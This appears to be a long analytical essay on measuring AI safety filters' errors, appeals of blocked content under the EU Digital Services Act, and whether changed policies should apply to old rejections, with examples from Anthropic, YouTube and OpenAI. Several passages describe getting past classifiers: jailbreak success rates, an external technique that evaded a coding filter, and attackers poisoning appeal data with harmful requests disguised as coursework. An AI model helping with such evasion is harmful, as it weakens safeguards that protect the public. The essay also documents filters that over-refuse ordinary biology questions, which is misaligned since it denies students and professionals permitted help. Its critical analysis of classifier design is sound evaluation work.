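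Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on passed requests that scored just below the filter's threshold. Suppose the filter blocks everything that scores above 0.50, and 20 of the 25 misses are among the 10,000 requests that scored between 0.40 and 0.50. Reviewers who read 1,500 requests chosen at random from that band would find about three misses. If they read 1,500 chosen from all the passed requests, they would probably find none. Because they read 15 percent of the band, three misses would suggest about 20 in the whole band. The weakness of this method is that the best disguised attacks get low scores, so reviewers would not see a jailbreak that scored 0.02.

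A second model can scan every request, including those the filter allowed. Suppose it finds 400 harmful requests among the same million, all confirmed by human reviewers. If the filter blocked 380 of them and allowed 20, its recall is about 95 percent. Since the filter blocked 475 harmful requests in total, there were probably about 475 / 0.95 = 500, including 25 it missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

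This works only if the two models make different mistakes. If attacks that get past the filter usually get past the second model too, the second model might find only 5 of the 25 misses, along with 395 of the requests that the filter blocked. The same calculation would then give an estimated recall of nearly 99 percent and only 6 estimated misses. This could easily happen with two classifiers trained on the same examples.

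Anthropic's search of its contractors' unfiltered chats also relied on a second model. According to The Next Web, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about nine for every million exchanges. Staff then read the 62 that hadn't come from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing, plus a random 30 of the testing transcripts, and judged a handful of conversations to be potentially dual-use. Having a model do nearly all the reading made the search feasible, but it also meant that staff would miss anything harmful that Sonnet 5 didn't flag.

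When Anthropic introduced Clio in 2024, it compared the tool's findings with those of its safety classifiers and found mistakes in both directions. The classifiers had sometimes missed harmful content when a user asked Claude to translate it. They had also flagged job seekers' own résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Clio could find the missed translations because it grouped conversations whether or not a classifier had flagged them. A store of flagged chats would have contained the résumés and combat statistics but not the missed translations.

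Companies can also test a filter with requests they already know are harmful. Anthropic has published results from such a test of its first-generation constitutional classifiers, which it trains from a written set of rules. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

Tests of this kind measure recall only for the attacks the testers thought of. Even for those attacks, a filter that catches all 300 prompts in a test could still miss as many as 1 percent of similar prompts.

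### Claude Fable 5, June to September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters it had deliberately made too broad. It reported that the filters triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, but that most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that the company put the robustness and coverage of its classifiers first so that it could launch sooner, and planned to improve their precision afterwards.

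An average across all sessions hides large differences between users. A programmer might rarely see a fallback, while a biology student might see one after almost every question. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, recorded fallbacks on about 8 percent of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another tester, found that nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions were refused.

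*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an undated outside test, used 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark. Fable's filter blocked 43 of them, or 36 percent, while Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
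| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The write-up emphasizes that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, but with only 15 questions in each subject, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The gap between the life sciences and philosophy is much too large to be explained by chance. All the questions were harmless, so the test couldn't show which harmful questions the filter would miss.

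The filters soon became stricter for programmers. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic trained a new classifier before Fable 5 returned on July 1. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The announcement gives no figure for that increase. Anthropic's tests found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so programmers may be facing these extra false flags for only a small gain in safety.

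Anthropic learned about this gap from people who got something past the filter. It might not have found the technique even by studying every request that Fable 5 had blocked.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company loosened the biology filter in August. Staff rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block and described harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, made new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it would "still generally trigger" for harmful requests and for dual-use research. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Questions about lab results, symptoms and ordinary coursework should now usually pass, but toxicology and virology remain restricted, so the atropine question might still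 fall back.

Anthropic did not publish a matching miss rate. "Generally" could mean 99 percent of harmful requests or 85 percent, and the fall in fallbacks doesn't show which. Suppose the filter in the worked example cut its harmless blocks by 85 percent, from 9,995 to about 1,500. Its total blocks would fall by 81 percent if it still caught 475 harmful requests, and by 82 percent if it caught only 400, even though its misses would quadruple from 25 to 100 in the second case.

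What the 85 percent refers to is also unclear. In August, Anthropic applied it to all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. A filter could meet the September description while toxicologists saw no improvement.

The August announcement doesn't mention stored rejections, but Anthropic could have used them. When it introduced the 30-day rule in June, it said the data would help it "identify and reduce false positives" as well as catch attacks, and on August 7 it would still have had business conversations going back to about July 8. Anthropic also tells users that their reports of wrongly blocked requests help it narrow the filters. But staff could have rewritten the rules and developed new examples from the revised rules without reading any chats. The August revision is therefore weak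 evidence either way on whether companies need to keep what they block.

Anthropic disclosed more about its method when it revised the cybersecurity filter in September. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the filter's recall on a set of harmful examples reached the top of the scale. To measure wrongful blocks, the company sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to pick out purely defensive work. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly less of that work than Fable 5's, but more than Claude Opus 5's.

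Anthropic avoided much of the selective labels problem by taking the sample from conversations with other models, since Fable's filter hadn't determined which ones were included. The sample would include defensive requests that the filter passes as well as those it blocks. But this required ordinary conversations, which a store of rejections wouldn't contain.

| Change | Evidence about harmless requests | Evidence about harmful requests |
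|---|---|---|
| Launch, June | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of an outside bug bounty |
| Coding filter, July | More wrongful flags, no figure | Amazon technique blocked in over 99% of cases |
| Biology filter, August | About 85% fewer fallbacks | No figure |
| Cybersecurity filter, September | About 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session | Top score on a set of harmful examples |

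### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Precision and recall both depend on someone deciding which requests were harmful. Anthropic's cybersecurity rules, which sort requests into four groups, show how much judgment this involves. Anthropic prohibits some requests outright, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use" requests, such as breaking into a client's network during an authorized security test. It allows many "low-risk dual use" requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but blocks a large share of them as part of its safety margin. Debugging and other benign work should pass, and the company considers any blocks there likely to be false positives.

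Suppose reviewers look at 100 blocked requests and find 10 for ransomware, 30 for authorized security tests, 40 for scans of public systems and 20 for debugging. A security consultant might count only the ransomware blocks as correct, which gives a precision of 10 percent. Precision rises to 40 percent if the reviewers count the whole high-risk group, ransomware and security tests, as correctly blocked, and to 80 percent if they also accept blocking scans as a safety margin.

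The same difficulty affects Anthropic's comparison between subjects. As of September, the company said its false positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and the development of frontier AI models. It charges for requests it blocks in these categories, even if it blocks them before giving any answer, so a mistaken block can cost a customer money. But the biology filter is designed to block a large share of dual-use questions. If Anthropic counts those blocks as correct, the filter could have a very low false positive rate and still block most of what a toxicologist asks. The company didn't publish the rates or explain how it calculates them.

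A change in the rules can also look like a gain in accuracy. Part of the 60 percent drop in cybersecurity interventions came from a decision to let Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities in source code. A classifier that had learned nothing new would also have intervened less often under that rule. To tell the two effects apart, a company could judge the old and new filters against the same version of the policy. (Whether it should then apply the new policy to past rejections is a separate question.)

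Reviewers make mistakes even with an agreed policy, and when harmful requests are rare, small error rates can greatly distort the estimate of a filter's precision. Of the 400 sampled blocks, about 18 are harmful and 382 harmless. If reviewers recognize 90 percent of the harmful ones but also mislabel 5 percent of the harmless ones, they will label about 35 as harmful, roughly 16 correctly and 19 incorrectly. They would report a precision of about 9 percent, twice the true figure. The margin of two percentage points covers only sampling error, not reviewers' mistakes.

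If the company knows its reviewers' error rates, it can correct the estimate:

true share = (reported share − share of harmless items condemned) / (share of harmful items recognized − share of harmless items condemned)

Here that is (0.089 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 4.5 percent. To learn those error rates, the company can mix in items whose correct labels several experts have already agreed on. It should also hide the filter's decision from reviewers, because seeing "Blocked, toxicology" above a question may make them more inclined to find something wrong with it.

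Reviewer errors make a random search for misses even less practical. Of the 112,000 passed requests that reviewers would have to read, about three would be real misses. If reviewers mistakenly flagged 5 percent of the harmless requests, somebody would also have to check about 5,600 false alarms.

Language models can grade far more requests than people can, and without a stranger reading them. But if a company trains the filter and the grader on the same written rules, they may make the same mistakes. If both classify an atropine question as dangerous, this shows that the company applies its rules consistently, but the question may still be harmless. People, preferably including some from outside the company, still need to review a sample of the grader's decisions.

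### Training a filter on its own decisions

A company that trains a new filter on the old filter's decisions avoids sorting the requests again, but it risks repeating the old filter's errors. If it labeled all 10,470 blocked requests as harmful, more than 95 percent of those labels would be wrong. If it also labeled everything that passed as harmless, the 25 misses would train the new filter to let similar attacks through. The student's question would be labeled as dangerous, and the next student to ask about atropine would probably be blocked with a higher score.

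User behavior can make this worse. If the filter blocks biology students often enough, many will stop asking or switch to another company's model, while attackers have more reason to persist. A larger share of the remaining biology requests will then be harmful, so the filter's precision will rise, and the company may conclude that the strict filter was right.

Human reviewers can sort the stored rejections into confirmed harmful requests and harmless ones that the filter should have passed. They cannot find harmful requests that the filter missed, because those never entered the store. Their corrections can therefore only justify loosening the filter. A company that learned only from reviewed rejections would tend to make its filter too permissive, and the new misses would not appear in its store.

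Reports of jailbreaks, by contrast, lead a company to block more, as happened with Fable 5's coding filter in July. A company that learned only from these reports would keep adding blocks, since a person who reports a jailbreak has no reason to mention the debugging questions that the fix will stop. The company needs evidence from both jailbreak reports and rejected requests, weighted by how common and how serious each kind of mistake is.

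Complaints and appeals are another source of corrections, but they come only from people who choose to object, and some of those people may be attackers. Someone who wanted help with a toxin could report hundreds of blocked questions as mistakes, each worded like coursework, hoping the company would add them to its training data as harmless. A company that reviewed each report individually, without comparing the accounts that sent them, might accept many of these.

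One defense against all these problems is a test set that the company never uses for training. It would include harmful requests from expert testers, harmless ones from a random sample of ordinary traffic, and difficult cases on which a panel had agreed. Before each release, the company could run the old and new filters on it and publish both error rates for each. The company would have to keep the harmful examples secret and add new attacks regularly, since a filter that scores 100 percent on last year's jailbreaks may do badly on this year's.

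## How often a second review reverses the first decision

AI companies publish very little about second reviews of messages their filters blocked. Social media platforms publish far more about removed posts, because EU law lets users challenge removals and requires platforms to report the results. Those reports are the closest large source of comparable evidence, but their percentages are easy to misread.

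### Three steps under the Digital Services Act

When a platform removes a post, such as one about prescription drugs, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. According to the European Commission, the statement must explain the removal and cite the law or term of service the platform relied on.

Article 20 then lets the user complain to the platform for free. The platform must accept complaints for at least six months. In the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, that period starts on the day the user learns of the decision.

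If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the user go to an outside dispute settlement body certified by a national regulator. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) count eleven of these bodies in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*. All are free for users, and the platform pays the costs even if it wins. Their rulings are not binding, but platforms must engage with them in good faith.

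Most disputes end in the platform's own complaint system. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions this way in two years, and that platforms reversed 30 percent of them. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* found a higher rate for the second half of 2025, when the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million decisions, or 39.1 percent. The platforms reported these figures themselves, and most of the complaints went to TikTok, Meta and Google.

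### Appeals Centre Europe

Appeals Centre Europe is a nonprofit dispute settlement body in Dublin that covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It asks the platform for the disputed content and decides whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. If the content doesn't arrive within 30 days, it may issue a default decision, which is a ruling for the user without a review. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 gives these results:

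| Outcome | Decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld the platform after review | 1,193 | 12% |
| Overturned the platform after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

Reviewers reversed 1,714 of the 2,907 decisions they reviewed, an overturn rate of 59 percent. A campaigner could truthfully cite the 88 percent of all decisions that users won, and a platform could cite the 17 percent in which reviewers found it wrong. If the center had seen the content in every case, the overturn rate could have been anywhere between those two figures.

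The 59 percent also combines different kinds of dispute:

| What the user objected to | Decisions after review | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The platform left harmful content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform removed the user's content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform suspended the user's account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

A blocked chatbot question is most like a removed post, so the 52 percent reversal rate for removed posts is a better comparison than the overall rate of 59 percent. Almost three-quarters of the reviewed cases are complaints about content left up. More than 1,000 of these came from three campaign groups, which won 68 percent of their cases. Without those groups, the overall rate would have been about 54 percent.

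Chatbots have no real equivalent of complaints about content left up. Anyone can see a hateful post and report it, but normally only the user sees a chatbot's harmful answer, and a user who wanted that answer has no reason to complain. Appeals against an AI filter would therefore reveal some of its false positives but almost none of its false negatives.

Some of the reversed removals resemble the pharmacology student's blocked question about atropine. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for November 2024 to August 2025 describes a Facebook group that Meta had suspended under its rules on restricted goods. The center found that Meta's policy allowed people to discuss the medical merits of prescription drugs, and Facebook restored the group. In another case, Facebook had removed a picture of a man checking himself for testicular cancer, although its nudity rules made an exception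 for such images.

The overturn rate has since risen. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) puts it at 74 percent for October 2025 to September 2026, a period that overlaps with the previous one by six months. The center had begun to take complaints about scams, which platforms often leave up, but these probably account for only a small part of the increase. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that the center reviewed content in nearly 5,000 decisions. If about 1,000 of those were scam cases with an 86 percent overturn rate, the rate for the rest would still be about 71 percent.

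### When the content never arrives

Most of the default decisions came from disputes over account suspensions. The center asks for the last post that led to the suspension, but platforms often reply that they can't find it or send something of little use, such as the user's profile description. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes.

YouTube sent the center nothing before September 2025 and cited privacy as the reason. In an AFP story that October, *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, a spokesperson said that the center "has not put in place the privacy safeguards necessary" for YouTube to share user data. YouTube also pointed out that it had its own appeals system.

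The privacy concern is reasonable, since the Discord intruder obtained ID photos that users had submitted for appeals. But YouTube and the center later finalized a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube sent its first items. Even so, Google supplied only two of the more than 850 pieces of content the center requested between October 2025 and September 2026. Safeguards were probably not the only obstacle, since the center says YouTube also maintains that the DSA doesn't cover comments.

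In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report results from User Rights, the Berlin dispute body where Eder and Russo work. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded cases. In cases about restricted content that the platform was expected to supply, 66 percent of the rulings were based on missing information, and nearly all of those favored the user. When User Rights carried out a full legal review, it found the platform's decision unjustified in 72.1 percent of cases.

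A default decision would be a poor remedy for a blocked AI request. A platform can restore a suspended account without knowing the reason for the suspension, but a chatbot can't answer a question that the company has deleted. The student could type the question again. A company also couldn't safely agree to rule for the user by default in biology, because someone who had asked how to make a nerve agent would win whenever the text was missing.

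### After the user wins

A successful appeal often changes nothing. Appeals Centre Europe said in its first report that Meta had implemented about half of the rulings against it that it had replied to. TikTok had replied in 20 cases and complied in ten. By March 2026 the center still wasn't receiving consistent data. It had sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three campaign groups and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out.

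User Rights has better records. At TikTok, the final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in almost 90 percent of cases, compared with about 13 percent at Meta's platforms. Those figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so there was nothing to change. Complainants ended up with what they wanted in 69 percent of cases at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and below 7 percent at Meta.

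Platforms also reverse some decisions as soon as an outside body contacts them. This happened in 35.8 percent of User Rights' completed cases, though the rate was over half at one platform and around 2 percent at another. Companies can evidently correct some mistakes just by taking a second look, prompted by the user's explanation. Anthropic or OpenAI could offer this second look without waiting for a law or an outside body.

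### Anthropic's account bans

The closest figures from an AI company concern banned accounts. The numbers for 2026 come from Anthropic (2026), and those for the previous half year from an earlier version of Anthropic's transparency page:

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
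| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Share of bans reversed | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold, while reversals grew about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes, or the mix of bans may have changed. Anthropic gives no breakdown that would help decide between these explanations.

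The 10.6 percent figure may understate how often reviewers side with the user, because Anthropic counts all appeals received, including any still undecided, and warns on its help page that replies are taking longer than normal. If reviewers had decided only 300,000 of the 398,000 appeals by the end of June, the success rate among decided appeals would be 14 percent.

The 0.4 percent equals the share of bans that were wrong only if every wrongly banned person appealed and won. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as appealed bans, Anthropic would have banned about 1.2 million accounts by mistake instead of 42,000. That estimate is probably too high, because the owners of fake accounts created in bulk have little reason to appeal. But some people with good cases also give up, or never learn that they can appeal.

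Bans are also only loosely related to filter decisions. Anthropic lists three reasons for them: repeated violations of its Usage Policy, breaches of its terms of service, and opening an account from a country it doesn't serve. Someone banned for the last reason may never have sent a message that a filter blocked.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

People choose whether to appeal, and that choice can affect the overturn rate more than the filter's accuracy does. Suppose two filters each block about 10,000 requests, and the reviewers never make a mistake:

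| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,995 | 500 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 475 | 9,500 |
| Share of blocks that were wrong | 95% | 5% |
| Appeals about harmless requests | 200 (2% of users) | 100 (20% of users) |
| Appeals about harmful requests | 190 (40% of users) | 95 (1% of users) |
| Overturn rate | 51% | 51% |

Filter A is the one from the earlier example of a million requests. Most of the people it blocks are students and nurses who rephrase the question instead of appealing, while attackers appeal persistently. Filter B makes far fewer mistakes, but the people it wrongly blocks care enough to appeal. Someone who saw only the appeals would think the two filters equally accurate.

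Charging a fee for appeals would also tend to raise the overturn rate, even if the platform's decisions stayed the same, because it would discourage users who think they are unlikely to win. Suppose getting a post restored is worth *V* to a user, who has a chance *p* of winning and pays a fee *f* that the platform refunds if the user wins. Appealing is worthwhile if *pV* > (1 − *p*)*f*, which means *p* > *f* / (*V* + *f*). If the post is worth €20 to the user and the fee is €5, appealing is worthwhile only for users who think they have more than a 20 percent chance, whereas with no fee it is worthwhile for anyone with any chance.

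Sullivan and colleagues think free appeals have damaged the system. They cite a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec in which people played a game modeled on content moderation. The platform's decisions became more accurate when the game included outside dispute settlement with binding rulings and a substantial fee, refunded to complainants who won. The final DSA, however, made the rulings non-binding and the fee optional. Because users can choose where to take a dispute, bodies that charged would lose business to those that didn't, and fees fell to zero. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never collected it.

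The three facilitate a working group of platforms, which pay for the appeals and so have an interest in having fewer of them. If free access had mainly brought in hopeless complaints, the center's overturn rate should have fallen as its caseload grew, but it rose. This isn't conclusive, because the center can only review cases where it has the content.

Close cases also raise the overturn rate. If a post is so borderline that half of all competent reviewers would remove it, two independent reviewers will disagree about half the time. An overturn rate of 52 percent for removed posts could therefore mean that platforms often break their own rules, or that users mainly appeal decisions that could have gone either way. An appeals body could distinguish these explanations by having two reviewers judge some cases independently and publishing how often they disagreed.

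Anthropic's own staff review its bans, and an outside body might reverse more of them. The nearest comparison is the 35 percent reversal rate for account suspensions at Appeals Centre Europe, which is independent of the platforms. But that figure rests on fewer than 150 cases, chosen largely by whether the platform could find the post.

### Complaining about one blocked answer

A user who objects to a single blocked answer has much weaker options than a banned user. Anthropic's help page lists an appeal form for bans, an email address for warnings, and a "Request a review" button for organizations whose access it has paused. It lists no appeal for a blocked message, so the student can only use the feedback button. Google also collects feedback on its Gemini app, but that is not an appeal either. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing includes an appeal, but only for business customers contesting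 action against their account.

EU law probably doesn't fill this gap. Article 17 of the *Digital Services Act* applies to hosting services, which store material for users, but the complaint rules in Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, which also spread that material to the public. A private chat doesn't spread anything to the public. The complaint rules also concern information the user provided, which fits a post, or perhaps a prompt, better than an answer written by a model.

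Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the DSA, and describes the model's training and prompt classifiers as protections that also apply outside that scope. Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large services in August, but as a search engine rather than a platform. This brings stricter supervision but doesn't appear to give users a right to challenge a blocked answer.

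A right to appeal might not help the student much anyway. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and the exam would be over by then. Most people whose answer is blocked can rephrase the question or ask another company's model within a minute, so probably far fewer than 3.5 percent would appeal. Those who did would be an even less representative group than people who have lost an account.

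### Appeals or audits

Some scholars, most prominently the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, think individual appeals are the wrong way to supervise automated moderation. Douek's *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) argues that regulators concentrate too much on correcting decisions about individual posts after the fact. The decisions that matter most come earlier, when a company designs its systems and settles how many mistakes of each kind it will accept, and reversing one removal doesn't change them. On this view, regulators should examine how the whole system performs.

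The time needed for reviews supports Douek's argument. If each of Anthropic's 398,000 appeals took five minutes to review, reviewers would spend about 33,000 hours on them. Reviewing a random sample of 3,500 bans at the same speed would take under 300 hours and give a much better estimate of how many bans were wrong. The sample would also include people who never appealed.

But an audit does not help the person whose account is still closed. Appeals can also bring in facts missing from the log, such as the nurse's reason for asking about overdoses, and reveal weaknesses that a small sample would miss. The Slovak group digiQ won 84 percent of its reviewed disputes about hate speech that platforms had left up. Nearly all the posts were in Slovak and had either got past automated filters or never been assessed. A random sample of posts from across Europe might have contained too few Slovak ones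 to show the problem.

The DSA uses both methods. The largest services must publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found these documents so long and legalistic that Tech Policy Press built an AI search tool for them. As a very large search engine, ChatGPT should now face such audits too, at least for the functions the designation covers. Auditors would then check the system as a whole for its European users, but still no one would have to reconsider a particular block.

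The Commission also runs a public database of platforms' statements of reasons, with identifying details removed. According to *Trading nuance for scale*, researchers used such statements to find inconsistencies in the reported practices of X, which claimed to rely only on manual moderation. The database doesn't include the posts themselves, so researchers can use it to find inconsistencies like these but not to check whether a particular removal was right.

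An appeal requires the text, its context and a link to the person who complained. If AI companies followed the DSA's timetable, the student, blocked on December 2, 2026, would have six months to complain, until early June 2027. An outside review could take another 90 days, so the company might have to keep the text until September. EU law also makes hosting services keep removed terrorist content for six months, but Anthropic ordinarily keeps API traffic for only 30 days.

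An auditor needs a random sample of both passed and blocked requests, with the scores, thresholds, and filter and policy versions, but rarely needs names. With a 30-day retention limit, a company could still run a thorough audit every month, but if a user complained after five weeks, there would be nothing left to review.

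## Whether a changed policy should be applied to old rejections

An appeal normally tests whether a block was correct under the rules at the time. But companies change their rules, so a block that was correct in December 2026 may conflict with the 2027 policy, and the change may come long after the deadline for appeals.

If a company loosens its rules, users may deserve to have old blocks reversed. If it tightens them, it may need to tell the police about an account it had previously only flagged. Wrongly lifting an old block on an exam question hurts nobody, but wrongly reporting an old conversation can send armed police to the home of someone who was only writing a violent story.

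### Bans that outlived YouTube's rules

YouTube has reconsidered some old bans after loosening its rules. In 2023 it stopped removing false claims that widespread fraud or errors occurred in past US presidential elections. According to Creator Handbook, it retired its separate COVID-19 rules in December 2024. CBS News explained that a broader policy on medical misinformation now covers the subject. By the time the COVID-19 rules were retired, YouTube had terminated many channels under the old rules.

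In principle, those creators could already benefit from the changes, because YouTube judges an appeal by the policy in force when it considers the appeal, not when it removed the channel. But creators have only one year to appeal, so whether a policy change helped them depended largely on when YouTube had banned them. Someone whose channel YouTube terminated in March 2021 over election claims had until March 2022, when the election rule still applied. Someone whose channel it terminated under the COVID-19 rules in June 2024 had until June 2025, six months after those rules had ended, and could have won the channel back.

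On September 23, 2025, Daniel Donovan, a lawyer for YouTube's parent company Alphabet, made a broader promise in writing to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, who had subpoenaed Google. The Washington Examiner's *Google vows to restore YouTube content creators banned over political speech* (2025) quotes Donovan's promise to give "all creators" an opportunity to return if YouTube had terminated their channels for repeated violations of the retired COVID-19 and election rules.

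The program that YouTube opened on October 9 was more limited. According to Bloomberg's *YouTubers Banned Over Covid, Election Misinfo May Soon Return* (2025), it focused particularly on people banned for things that the rules now allow. But they could request only a new, empty channel, and had to wait at least a year after the ban. They did not get their subscribers back, though they could re-upload old videos that complied with current rules. YouTube excluded anyone it had banned for copyright infringement and anyone who had since deleted their channel or Google account.

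Approval isn't automatic either. MediaPost's *YouTube Explains Why Only Some Banned Creators Will Be Welcomed Back* reported that reviewers look at every channel a creator has owned and at conduct outside YouTube, and that anyone they turn down gets no further chance. It also quoted a spokesperson saying the team "stands by their enforcement decisions". YouTube was offering these creators clemency without conceding that any of the bans had been mistaken.

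The early results were uneven. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative content creators doubt YouTube’s free speech turnaround* reported that YouTube had fully restored the old channel of the streamer Sneako, whom it had banned three years earlier under its COVID-19 rules. Tim Gionet, another banned streamer, received only a new channel, without his roughly 100,000 former subscribers. YouTube told him it had banned him for hate speech, a reason he disputes. The commentator Lauren Chen, whose ban involved a policy on political influence operations, applied and learned she was ineligible, but not why. Alex Jones and Nick Fuentes opened new channels without applying, and YouTube removed them.

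Gionet also wanted a recording of his meeting with the activist Charlie Kirk, who has since died. He said he had no other copy and that YouTube responded to his request by threatening to terminate his new channel. Permission to re-upload old videos does little for a creator who relied on YouTube to store them.

Even creators who still have their videos may not recover their audience. Joseph Mercola, an opponent of COVID-19 vaccines, had more than 300,000 subscribers when YouTube terminated his channel in 2021. He began posting again in March 2024, before the program existed, and had about 27,800 subscribers in October 2025.

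YouTube does not appear to have published how many creators have applied or returned. When the program opened, Gutelle (2025) wrote that its real purpose would become clear once people saw which channels came back and how many. In August 2026, YouTube's help page still described the program as a gradual pilot. Without totals, outsiders can't tell whether YouTube has kept Donovan's promise to "all creators" or has readmitted only a few well-known ones.

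*Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a newer experiment in which YouTube gives some channels facing termination for spam 30 days to fix or remove the offending videos. These channels can also delete their whole library and keep their subscribers. If YouTube later decided that its spam rules had been too strict, creators who deleted everything might have nothing left to restore.

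### Whose pressure changed the rule

In the same letter, Donovan wrote that officials in the Biden administration had repeatedly pressed Alphabet to remove COVID-19 videos that broke none of its rules. He called such pressure "unacceptable and wrong". Raskin (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the letter "reads like a coerced confession" and contradicted the testimony of 20 Alphabet employees. He noted that the letter gave the committee's Republicans the admission they had sought for three years.

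This dispute complicates the case for applying new rules to old decisions. If a company applies every new policy to its whole archive, a government that can push it into changing a policy also gains influence over past decisions. A later government could push for the opposite change, and the company would have to reverse the same cases again. Publishing the reason for each change would help users see whether the company was responding to new evidence or only to government pressure.

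The reason a policy changed also affects what the company owes people. Removing a post about a fake COVID-19 cure in 2020 could have been right even if the company would leave the same post up today, when it is less dangerous. The company might restore that post, but it has no mistake to correct. It owes more to people whose claims it removed as false while the evidence was unsettled.

### The claim that the virus was man-made

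In February 2021, Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was man-made to the list of false claims it would remove. On May 26, the day President Biden announced that he had ordered US intelligence agencies to look further into the virus's origin, Facebook stopped removing the claim. It cited "ongoing investigations" and advice from public health experts, but had not concluded that the claim was true.

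Facebook's announcement dealt with future removals and did not mention the posts it had already taken down. The company does not seem to have said publicly whether it restored them. Someone who made the claim on May 20 could have lost a post, and perhaps received a strike, for a sentence that Facebook allowed a week later.

If Facebook had recorded which false claim led to each removal, it could have found the affected posts with a simple search. But a post about the origin of the virus might also have told readers to drink bleach, and Facebook might have recorded only one of the two claims, so reviewers would have needed the full text before putting the post back.

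The same applies to AI filters that check answers against a reference document, as the AWS tool does. Suppose a bank discovers that its fee schedule was wrong throughout November. It could recheck the answers that the filter blocked that month against the corrected schedule, then contact the customers who should have received them. It would need the blocked answers, the questions and a way to reach the customers. It should also look at the answers that passed in November, because some of those probably repeated the wrong fee.

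### Tumbler Ridge

Lives can also depend on whether old flags are reviewed again. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the messages and debated whether to alert the police, according to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*.

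OpenAI banned the account for violating its usage policy but told no one outside the company. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote that the company had found no "credible and imminent planning". British Columbia disputes this explanation in a lawsuit, alleging that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders did not act on the warning (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

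On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five children aged 11 to 13 at her former school, and shot herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported about 25 people injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. When Van Rootselaar's name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, and it gave the police that one too.

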